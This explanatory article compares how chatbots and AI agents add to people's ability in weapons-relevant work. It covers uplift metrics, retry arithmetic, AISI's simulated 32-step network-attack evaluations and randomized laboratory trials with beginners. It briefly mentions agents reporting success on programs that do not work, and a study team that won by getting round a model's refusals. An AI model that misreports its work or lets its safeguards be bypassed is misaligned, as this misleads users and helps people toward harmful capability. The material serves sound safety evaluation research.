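# How AI agents and chatbots differ in the help they give to weapons-relevant technical work

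## What uplift means, and how an agent differs from a chatbot

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can help a person with technical work by answering questions, or by taking over part of the work by writing code, running it, reading the output and trying again. Researchers, AI companies and governments want to know how much either kind of help adds to what someone could do with dangerous technology, which they call uplift. They ask this most often about biological weapons, and increasingly about conventional weapons and cyberattacks.

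A harmless project shows how the two kinds of help differ. A hobbyist's model aircraft drifts off course in a side wind, and she wants a small program for its control board that steers it back. She knows a little programming and has a flight simulator on her laptop. A chatbot will give her a program and some advice within a minute, but the program will probably misbehave on the first try, and she will have to find out why herself. An agent with access to the simulator can write the program, fly the simulated aircraft, read the flight log, change the program and fly again, perhaps forty times in an evening.

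| Step | What she does with a chatbot | What she does with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal | Describes the aircraft and the problem | Describes the aircraft, the problem and what counts as success |
| Setting up | Installs the simulator | Installs the simulator and gives the agent access to it |
| Writing the program | Copies each answer into a file | Nothing |
| Testing | Runs every simulated flight | Nothing, or a few spot checks |
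| Finding the fault | Reads the log and puts the fault into words | Nothing, unless the agent gets stuck |
| Stopping | Judges whether the result is good enough | Judges whether the result is good enough |
| Building and flying | Buys parts, solders, flies, repairs | Buys parts, solders, flies, repairs |

In chat use, a person asks, a model answers, and the person does all the work between answers. In agentic use, the model acts through tools over many steps, receives the results of its actions and revises its work. The software that makes this possible is called a scaffold, and it gives the model tools, memory and a way to plan. The same model can do more inside a better scaffold, so a test result applies to the model and its scaffold together. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than a hundred experts, notes that outside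 testers have reportedly used scaffolds to draw stronger cyber capabilities out of some models than tests before release had found.

The boundary between chatbots and agents is not sharp. A chatbot that searches the web already uses a tool, and a user who pastes every error message back into the chat window is doing by hand what an agent's scaffold does automatically. The important difference is whether the user or software carries the result of one attempt into the next. Having software do this saves labour, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it gives people fewer chances to step in when an agent goes wrong.

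### Measuring against a baseline

Uplift is how much better a person or group does at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. The baseline is what the same people, or a comparable group, achieve without the AI, usually with only internet access. If the hobbyist could have found a finished program on a model-flying forum in ten minutes, an AI that writes the same program gives her almost no uplift, however impressive the code. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on how to run uplift studies, defines harmful uplift as the extra ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow.

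The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured uplift. People can now download capable models for free, so what they would otherwise have arguably includes last year's AI. A new model might show a large gain over a search engine but a small one over its predecessor. The first comparison is a better measure of how much AI in general has changed what people can do, and the second of how much the new release adds. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for this kind of experiment, criticizes many capability thresholds (the levels of dangerous ability at which developers promise stronger safeguards) for not specifying whether the people in the comparison already have AI.

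Uplift can be reported as a difference or as a ratio. Suppose that 2% of people finish a task with the internet alone and 6% finish it with AI. The difference is 4 percentage points, meaning that four more people in every hundred succeed and 94 still fail. The ratio is three, so one can also report that AI tripled the success rate. The same result can sound negligible or alarming, depending on which figure is reported.

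Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to measure uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people with AI and H is the performance of people alone. They argue that because the ratio has no units, it can be used to compare very different tasks. If nobody succeeds without AI, H is zero and U becomes infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

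The ratio is least stable at the low success rates that matter most here. If one of the two people who succeeded in the baseline group had failed, the ratio would have jumped from three to six, while the difference would have changed by only one point. If one person succeeds by luck and nobody in the baseline group does, the ratio is infinite. The ratio also needs a scale with a true zero, which expert marks from 1 to 9 lack, so a plan marked 6 is not "twice as good" as a plan marked 3. Anyone reading an uplift figure should look for both the ratio and the difference, and for the raw counts behind them.

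*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* found that the major organisations use "uplift" in different senses, so it also helps to check which one a writer means. The research institute RAND has used it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) used it only for help to bad actors with real harmful tasks. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses it in much the same sense but without defining how to measure it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has applied it to the improvement of one model version over another, which doesn't involve human performance.

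### Capability and risk

Capability is what a model can do alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that the leading model scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialised questions about laboratory troubleshooting, while virologists answering within their own fields scored 22.1%. That result is striking, but it doesn't measure how far a person would get with the model's help. The person might not know what to ask, might distrust a correct answer, or might understand the answer but lack the manual skill to carry it out. A knowledgeable user can also catch the model's mistakes, so that the two together do better than either would alone.

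For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues want every study to test people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The AI-alone condition shows when the "joint" result is just the model's output, passed along by a human. Agentic use makes this more likely. If the hobbyist types one sentence and the agent does the rest, she has little effect on the program. Testing the agent alone is then a fair guide to how much it helps her with the programming, but still a poor guide to whether her aircraft will fly.

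Risk is a broader concept still. Bengio and colleagues define it as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Chan and colleagues stress that in biology it depends not only on the AI but also on the user's knowledge and intentions, their access to a laboratory and materials, and the safeguards in place. Roughly, the expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. If AI raises that chance from 2% to 6% and nothing else changes, the expected number triples. If nobody is trying, or nobody can obtain the materials, it stays at zero. If AI also convinces more people that they could carry out a project, the number of attempts rises too, and the expected number of successes more than triples. Trials can measure the success rate under test conditions, but estimating the number of attempts requires records of misuse and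 intelligence work.

### Who gains, and in which part of the work

Novice uplift goes to people without training in a field, and it enlarges the pool of people who could do something dangerous. Expert uplift goes to people who already have that training, and it lets this much smaller group work faster or attempt more ambitious projects. Bengio and colleagues describe an open debate over which kind AI mainly provides.

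Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in one field can use AI to move into a neighbouring one. Specialists get speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. State programmes may gain little relative to their already high baseline, but a small improvement there can matter more in absolute terms because they have trained staff and good equipment to use it.

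Agentic use could shift this pattern. Of the steps in the table, finding the fault takes the most skill, and the agent takes it over, which should favour novices. But a novice would struggle to notice when an agent reports success on a program that does not work. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

Biologists distinguish work done on a computer (in silico), such as designing a molecule, from work done with physical biological materials (in the wet lab), such as growing cells. Engineering has the same divide between the simulator and the workbench. Much of the physical side is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The hobbyist has some of this knowledge if she can feel that a hinge is too stiff before the aircraft flies.

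Tacit knowledge is the main reason to think that AI helps less with laboratory work than with work on a computer, and Chan and colleagues interpret the trials of 2025 and 2026 that way. They also cite a dissenting analysis, which holds that researchers have overstated the barrier tacit knowledge poses. Some evidence supports the dissent. Bengio and colleagues report that models can already supply some kinds of tacit knowledge, for instance by diagnosing a failed procedure, and can give such advice live over video. Agents can also operate some laboratory equipment directly. Still, a person who has the right advice must carry it out, with materials that may be hard to get.

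All of this work is dual use, meaning that it can serve beneficial or harmful ends. For example, drones that survey crops and drones that carry explosives both need a program that holds their course. Dual use makes safeguards difficult, because a single request often gives no clue to its purpose. It also makes research possible, because researchers can study harmless tasks that require similar skills. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers often use these benign proxy tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, because laws and treaties restrict experiments on real weapons work. It is uncertain how well success at the proxy predicts success at the dangerous task, and Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to test that link instead of assuming it.

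### The first studies tested chat use

Early uplift research studied chat because nearly everyone used language models that way in 2023. Chat also fitted the fear at the time that a model would gather scattered information and explain it to someone who could not have found or understood it alone. Chat was also safer to study, because experimenters can log and contain it much more easily than a model with tools.

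The first of the two best-known studies is RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four fictional scenarios. Each team had seven weeks, and at most 80 hours per member, to write a plan. Four teams had only the internet. The other eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023, through a custom chat interface. Four biology experts and four security experts marked the plans from 1 to 9. The study combined the biological and operational marks as a geometric mean (the square root of their product), so that a high mark on one could not make up for a very low mark on the other.

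Teams with the internet alone averaged 3.52 and teams with AI averaged 3.30. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan reached the satisfactory range.

Twelve plans are too few to settle much, though. The study's test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a loss of roughly 1.2 points to a gain of roughly 0.8. Differences between the teams seem to have mattered more than the AI did. Mouton and colleagues added three further teams, all with AI. Two of them had little background in biology or language models, and they finished last and third from last among the fifteen. The third, whose members knew how to get round a model's refusals, came first, although fewer experts marked its plan. The researchers attributed its success in biology to diligent reading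 of published papers. One of the two models also refused so many detailed questions that its users turned to Google instead, so the result partly reflects the safeguards of 2023.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger experiment with individuals. Fifty participants had doctorates in biology and laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone had the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Participants wrote answers to five tasks in a session of up to five hours, and experts who did not know which answers had AI help marked them out of 10. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy mark by 0.88 for those with doctorates and 0.25 for the students.

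Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI applied a stricter standard to allow for the many comparisons it was making. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant had OpenAI tested it alone. "No significant effect" is therefore accurate, but it depends on the correction. The correction suits this subject badly because it guards against false alarms, while the more serious error here is to miss a real danger, as OpenAI itself observed. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend reporting results with and without the correction, and claiming safety only when the data rule out an effect of worrying size. Neither study could rule out such an effect. The gap between 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students also doesn't establish that experts gain more, because the experts used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions and the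 students used the ordinary one.

Both studies are now dated. Bengio and colleagues say the early null results came from small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants, and quickly went out of date as models improved. Both studies also assessed only written work. OpenAI concluded that instructions were easier to find online than it had expected, and that laboratory access and expertise were the more likely bottleneck. RAND's team cited a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years, 36 of which used a biological weapon.

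For security reasons, OpenAI also ran GPT-4 with its tools switched off, including web browsing and data analysis. It acknowledged that turning them on "could non-trivially improve the usefulness" of the model. No model in either study could run a test, read the result and try again.

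## How repeated testing and correction change the odds of finishing a project

Engineers seldom get a design right the first time. They build it, test it, work out why it failed, revise it and start again, in a loop called the design cycle. The chatbots in the early uplift studies could help with the design and, if a user described a fault well enough, with diagnosing it. An agent can carry out the whole cycle if every step happens on a computer.

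### What a chatbot and an agent supply at each step

Chatbots and agents differ least at the design step, since both can propose a plan. But a chatbot works only from what the user gives it, while an agent can also look through the project's existing files. If the hobbyist with the drifting aircraft forgets to mention a second program that moves the rudder, an agent may find it.

The gap widens at the building and testing steps, which a chatbot leaves to the user. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), an economic study of AI coding tools, distinguishes two kinds of agent that take over these steps. Supervised agents work while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work alone on a remote computer and notify the developer when there are changes to review.

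When diagnosing a fault, an agent receives the whole test output, but a chatbot user has to choose which part to paste in, and a beginner may leave out the line that matters.

To revise its work, an agent needs a record of what it has already tried, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long project exceeds that limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), used a scaffold in which the model summarised the older part of the record whenever the whole passed 130,000 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The summary then replaced that older part. If a summary leaves out why an attempt failed, the agent may repeat the mistake later.

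A user can also run ten copies of an agent at once, whereas with ten chat windows she would have to test each answer herself. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that the models answered without tools, splitting the work raised the share solved from 42% to 61%. On SWE-Bench Pro, where a model repairs real software over many actions, the share rose only from 67% to 70%, and the ten short runs outperformed the long one only near the largest token budget tested. Work in which later steps depend on earlier ones needs long runs, and newer models generally gained less from splitting. The figures count a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it, so someone still has to pick out the right answer.

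### The arithmetic of steps and retries

Suppose a project has k necessary steps, each of which succeeds with probability p. If the steps are independent, the project succeeds with probability p^k. If the person or agent can try each step n times, a step fails only when all n tries fail, so each step succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose a hypothetical project requires six steps, each with a 50% chance of success per try. With one try per step, the project succeeds 1.6% of the time (0.5^6). With up to three tries, each step succeeds 87.5% of the time and the project 45% of the time (0.875^6). The extra tries make the project about 29 times as likely to succeed, even though the chance of success on each try is still 50%.

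Most of this gain comes from testing after every step, because a failure then means repeating only that step instead of the whole project. If the result became known only at the end, the chance that at least one of three complete attempts would succeed would be just 4.6%.

A person using a chatbot can also retry, so the agent's number of tries should be compared with the number she would make by hand. If she would try each step twice, she finishes 18% of the time. The agent's three tries then multiply her chance by 2.5, much less than the 29-fold gain over a single try. An agent therefore helps most when a person would otherwise have given up early.

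Suppose the project also has a seventh, physical step, which succeeds 10% of the time and which AI does not help with. The chance of finishing falls from 1.6% to 0.16% with one try per computer step, and from 45% to about 4.5% with three. Three tries still make finishing 29 times as likely as one try does, but the difference shrinks from 43 percentage points to 4.3. Even an agent that never failed at a computer step could not raise the chance of finishing above 10%. Doubling the success rate of the physical step would double the chance of finishing, whatever the agent did.

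### Failures often repeat

The retry formula holds only if each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, but real failures often recur for the same reason. An agent that has misunderstood how the side wind acts on the aircraft will probably repeat the mistake in its second program.

METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, runs each agent several times on the same tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of these runs in which the attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time. If the runs were independent, this would have happened only about 60% of the time. Much of the apparent chance in an agent's average success rate therefore comes from fixed differences between tasks it can do and tasks it can't.

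This can greatly reduce the benefit of retries. Suppose that in the invented project each step has a 30% chance of being beyond the agent's ability, and that the agent succeeds 71% of the time on the steps within its ability. Each step still has a 50% chance of success on the first try, and the six-step project still succeeds 1.6% of the time with one try per step. But three tries per step raise that to only 10%, instead of 45%, and unlimited tries to no more than 12%.

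The AISI experiments show the same pattern. McFadyen and colleagues let six models submit answers repeatedly to questions from Humanity's Last Exam and told them each time whether they were right. The models were right on the first submission about a quarter of the time and eventually about half the time. Independent tries at that rate would have passed 50% by the third submission, but the models needed 13 submissions to make 90% of their gain. They also tended to repeat themselves. The scaffold stopped a run after three successive answers with the same meaning, and when the models weren't told whether they were right, at least 92% of the runs on the mathematics, medicine and software-repair tasks ended that way.

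### How success falls with length

The other part of the model, p^k, implies that success falls steeply as projects get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that METR's data fitted a version of this idea in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

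Ord's model predicts that the length of task at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR had measured 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the 80% length is four to six times shorter than the 50% length across models, which is also a wider gap than Ord's model predicts. By either estimate, an agent that can sometimes do an hour's work is reliable only on much shorter tasks.

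Ord later concluded instead that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao argues that the data can't support that conclusion either. Suppose each task has a constant failure rate, which is higher for hard tasks than for easy ones. Most successes on long tasks will then come from the easy ones, and the combined curve will flatten as though agents failed less often late in a task.

Repeated runs can help test whether the failure rate within a task is constant. If it were, four runs of a one-hour task would carry the same risk as one run of a four-hour task, and the task length at which all four runs succeed half the time should be a quarter of the length at which a single run does. Zhao cites an estimate that the length for four runs is shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. Either failures become more likely as a task proceeds, or the time a human needs for a task only roughly indicates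 how hard it is for an AI. METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations. The p^k model therefore helps explain why long projects fail, but it is unreliable for predicting how often a particular project will fail.

### Some errors give no signal

Retrying a step also requires knowing that it failed. McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right in one set of tests, and only that its answer had been saved in the other. Repeated submissions raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 25 percentage points with this feedback and by 9 without it. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks done by typing commands into a computer, the models made 90% of their gain within 5 submissions with the feedback and needed up to 14 without it.

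Even the smaller gain of 9 points overstates the practical benefit, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any submitted answer was right. A real user would have to guess which answer to trust. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on a set of medical questions, where models found a good answer and then revised it into a worse one.

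McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback on correctness most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof. It is less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning. METR reported in 2025 that agents struggled more in settings without clear feedback, though the models it studied are now old.

Much of the planning for dangerous projects has no test that a computer can run. An agent can rewrite a laboratory plan forty times, and the extra rounds may remove contradictions and obvious mistakes, but only carrying out the plan shows whether it works.

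### What a trial costs

The number of tries depends on the time, labor and materials each one takes. A software test may take seconds, and a failed one leaves everything as it was. In a laboratory, cells take days to grow, and each trial uses materials and labor. A hardware trial may require a whole prototype, and a failed rocket test uses up the rocket.

Suppose each trial of a step has a 10% chance of success and someone has a month to complete the step. If a trial takes a minute, success is close to certain, as long as the trials are independent. If a trial takes three days, there is time for ten, and the chance of at least one success is 65%. If each trial needs a prototype that takes three weeks to build, there is time for only one, and the chance stays at 10%.

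A laboratory with enough space and materials can also run trials side by side, but ten samples prepared at the same time with the same mistake count as only one trial.

When trials are expensive, AI can help by making each one more likely to succeed. If better advice raises the chance of success per trial from 10% to 20%, a person with one prototype doubles her overall chance, while a person with ten laboratory trials goes from 65% to 89%. Good diagnosis therefore brings the largest proportional gain when trials are scarce. Chatbots can supply much of that diagnosis, so agents have a smaller advantage over them in this kind of work than in software.

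Researchers test agents on drone software in simulators, which can replace some physical trials with less expensive ones. The agent gets as many tries as it needs, but it improves the design for the simulator's conditions. If the simulated wind is steadier than real wind, a design that flies successfully forty times in simulation may crash outdoors. The simulator reduces the number of prototypes needed only to the extent that its results hold in real flights.

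Some failures also end the project. A prototype may injure its builder, or an attempt to buy materials may attract the police. If each failed try in the invented six-step project has a 20% chance of ending it, the chance of finishing with up to three tries per step falls from 45% to 23%. Allowing ten times as many tries would not bring it back to 45%, because every additional failure brings another chance of being stopped.

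### A measured chain of 32 steps

Cyber operations are the best place to measure long chains of steps, since the whole project takes place on computers. AISI built "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished and completed 16 steps on average.

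In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos version also completed a second network, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, finishing 3 times in 10 would imply a success rate of about 96.3% per step (the 32nd root of 0.3), and finishing 6 times in 10 would imply about 98.4%. Over a chain this long, an improvement of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the chance of finishing. AISI did not measure these per-step rates.

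The per-step rates already include retries, because the agent could correct itself during a run. A step that succeeds two times in three on a single try would also reach 96.3% with three independent tries. An agent can therefore have a high completion rate on a long chain even if many of its attempts fail, as long as it notices the failures and tries something else.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone could still produce a gap at least as large as 3 versus 6 successes about a quarter of the time. The steps were also probably not equally hard. If every step had a 96.3% chance of success, a run would get through about 18 steps on average. The April version averaged 22, which suggests that its failures clustered at later, harder steps, though with so few runs this difference could also be due to chance.

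According to *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark from the AI security testing company Irregular, models often do well at individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or repair errors that their own actions caused. A test of the whole chain measures these abilities, which tests of separate skills miss. Multiplying success rates from separate tests could therefore overstate the chance of completing the whole chain.

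AISI points out that the simulation also had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off security alerts. On a defended network, a failed action that set off an alert could end the attempt. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) say in the RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that relevant tests now probably need live defenders, because AI capabilities have outgrown simpler settings. However, AISI capped each run at 100 million tokens and found that performance was still rising at the cap, so attackers with more computing power might do better than these results suggest.

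### When the later steps cannot keep up

In the invented example with a physical step, the ratio stayed at 29. That result assumes that the person can build every finished design. If an agent finishes thirty designs in the time she once needed for one, but she can build only two, most of the designs go unbuilt and the ratio also shrinks.

This happens on a large scale in ordinary software development. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Using autocomplete, supervised agents and autonomous agents together raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and the number of releases (finished versions that developers publish) by only 30%.

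The increase shrinks at almost every stage between writing code and publishing it:

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Changes submitted for review | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

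Each column shows what one kind of tool adds by itself. Demirer and colleagues could not measure the effect of autonomous agents on releases, because those agents do not publish releases themselves. The 30% increase in releases therefore excludes autonomous agents, which are included in the 180% increase in commits. Without them, commits increase by about 140%, still far more than releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a "weak link" model, in which each stage combines material from the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing and deciding. If the material grows by a factor A while human effort stays the same, then with their best-fitting values, output grows by the factor (0.75 × A^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3). Twice as much code therefore gives 43% more output at the next stage. No amount of code can raise that stage's output by more than 59%, because the people there can't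 handle more. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and they fitted it only to the autocomplete results, so it is more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for measuring it.

The estimates could also be too high if developers tend to adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period. To check for this, the study looked at Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting rise in commits of about 23% after people adopted it. That is far below the 109% for supervised agents, but larger than the increase in releases. The study also couldn't measure software quality directly. App stores received more new apps, with no matching rise in total use.

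Eastwood's September 2026 article for MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports that the researchers attribute the gap to human processes that had stayed the same. But supervised agents increased files, commits and changes submitted for review by much more than the model fitted to autocomplete predicted, which suggests that agents help directly with those stages as well as with writing code. If agents take over more of the reviewing, the bottleneck will shift to whatever people still do by hand.

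Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply outside software, the field where AI is most advanced. For a project that ends in a laboratory or workshop, the useful comparison is between the number of designs an agent can finish and the number its user has the equipment, materials and skill to try.

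## What controlled trials with people have found

Researchers use randomized controlled trials to measure how much AI helps people get from a question to a working result. They give AI to some participants, withhold it from others and compare how many succeed. In biology, the public trials have mostly tested beginners using chatbots, so they measure the uplift from chatbots directly but provide only indirect evidence about agents.

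### How an uplift trial works

In a trial, researchers randomly assign people to groups, called arms. If participants could choose their group, the most motivated might all pick the AI, and researchers could not tell whether the AI or their motivation had helped them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The team used a harmless virus and kept the tasks separate so that the work never produced anything dangerous. An independent statistician assigned 77 people to a group with AI and internet access, and 76 to a group with internet access alone.

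People in the internet arm could search the web, watch YouTube and read forums, but could not post questions. Firewalls blocked every AI tool the team knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists secret AI use in the control group as a major threat to such trials, because it makes the two arms more alike, which hides part of the uplift. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm said they had occasionally used AI, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

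Researchers also have to name one main result, the primary outcome, before they see any data. A trial that measures twenty unrelated outcomes has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference by luck (1 − 0.95^20), and researchers who chose their main result afterwards could pick that one. Hong and colleagues publicly registered theirs in advance as the share of people in each arm who completed all three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). After the trial, they lowered the pass mark for virus production because they had given participants too little material to reach the original one, but they did not yet know who had been in which arm.

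Scorers should not know which arm a sample came from, since they might unconsciously favour one. Participants in the laboratory trial therefore handed in their samples under code numbers, and two couriers who did no scoring mixed the samples from both arms. Participants always know whether they have AI, though, and that knowledge alone may make them more confident or less persistent.

Hong and colleagues' trial lasted eight weeks, and they counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. This is standard practice, because bad advice from an AI could be one reason people give up, and leaving them out would then make the AI look more helpful than it was.

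### Why rare successes need large trials

A well-run trial can still miss a real effect if few people succeed in either arm. Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. The number of people needed in each arm is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, and 7.85 is the constant for 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

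In the laboratory trial, 6.6% of the internet arm completed the core tasks. If AI doubled that to 13.2%, the formula gives about 320 people per arm to detect the difference, or 640 in total, about four times as many as took part. The table shows how much the required number changes with the size of the effect and the baseline.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
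| 6.6% | 9.2% (1.4 times) | about 1,640 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% (2 times) | about 320 |
| 6.6% | 19.8% (3 times) | about 100 |
| 6.6% | 33% (5 times) | about 35 |
| 30% | 60% (2 times) | about 40 |

These figures allow for an effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues tested only whether AI helped, so they needed fewer participants to detect a doubling, about 250 per arm, but that is still more than three times as many as they had.

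The research team had planned for much higher success rates. Its pilot work suggested that 18.8% of participants would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. To detect a gap that wide, 75 people per arm are enough even at 90% power. The experts and experienced forecasters the team surveyed expected 12% to finish without AI and 27% with it. After the trial, the team calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

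Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because missing a real danger is a worse mistake here than a false alarm. They give a fivefold increase as an example of such an effect. Detecting that increase from a 6.6% baseline takes about 56 people per arm, so the laboratory trial was large enough for that. Detecting a doubling with the same power takes about 530 per arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* guards more strictly against false alarms by setting the significance threshold for new causal claims at 0.005 instead of 0.05. With that threshold, detecting a doubling takes about 540 people per arm at 80% power and about 810 at 95%.

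### Beginners in the laboratory

Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues had 39 four-hour sessions. They received a goal for each task, a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but had to work out the procedure themselves and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Participants in the AI arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers (separate models that block dangerous requests) that normally protect some of them.

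Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. With one more success in the AI group and one fewer in the other, the AI group would have had the higher rate.

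More people succeeded at the individual tasks, so those comparisons are more informative. The AI arm had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The gap was clearest in growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059), and the AI arm succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). This second comparison is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests, because it excludes people who dropped out after random assignment and is one of several that the team made without correcting for multiple testing.

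Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also built a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. A modest benefit is most likely, but there may be none. This analysis deserves less weight than the primary outcome because they chose it after the trial. Its most useful result may be the upper limit, which suggests that, for these users and models, AI is unlikely to make success at a task more than about 2.6 times as likely on average.

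The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm completed the step. These results are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task must have passed the first four. A group that started more tasks would therefore be ahead at most of the later steps too. The AI arm did start more tasks, which suggests that the models helped people get past the first obstacles, such as finding out which method to use.

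A smaller study suggests something similar, but with far less certainty. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Over three days, each tried to make ordinary laboratory bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT running OpenAI's o1 model.

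On the first attempt, three of the five participants with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had finished, and chemical analysis confirmed the product for three people with AI and two without. Staff helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised success in both groups and made it harder to see what the AI contributed.

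Romero-Severson and colleagues' conclusions about choosing a task also apply to larger trials. They recommend a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because if most people can finish without AI, there is little room for improvement. The laboratory trial in Massachusetts used such a task, but it was so hard that almost nobody with AI could complete it either. A more practical recommendation is to divide the work into segments and let everyone attempt each one, even after failing the one before. Each participant then provides several results, and the researchers can see where the AI helped.

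### What the laboratory participants did with the models

People in the AI arm of the larger trial sent an average of 23 messages a day, but their total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Hong and colleagues found no sign that heavier users did better at growing cells. However, their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit, and people who are struggling may ask more questions, which would hide such a benefit.

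Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of sick-looking cells is often the easiest way for a beginner to ask what went wrong. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, those with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it came to think it would have helped them more.

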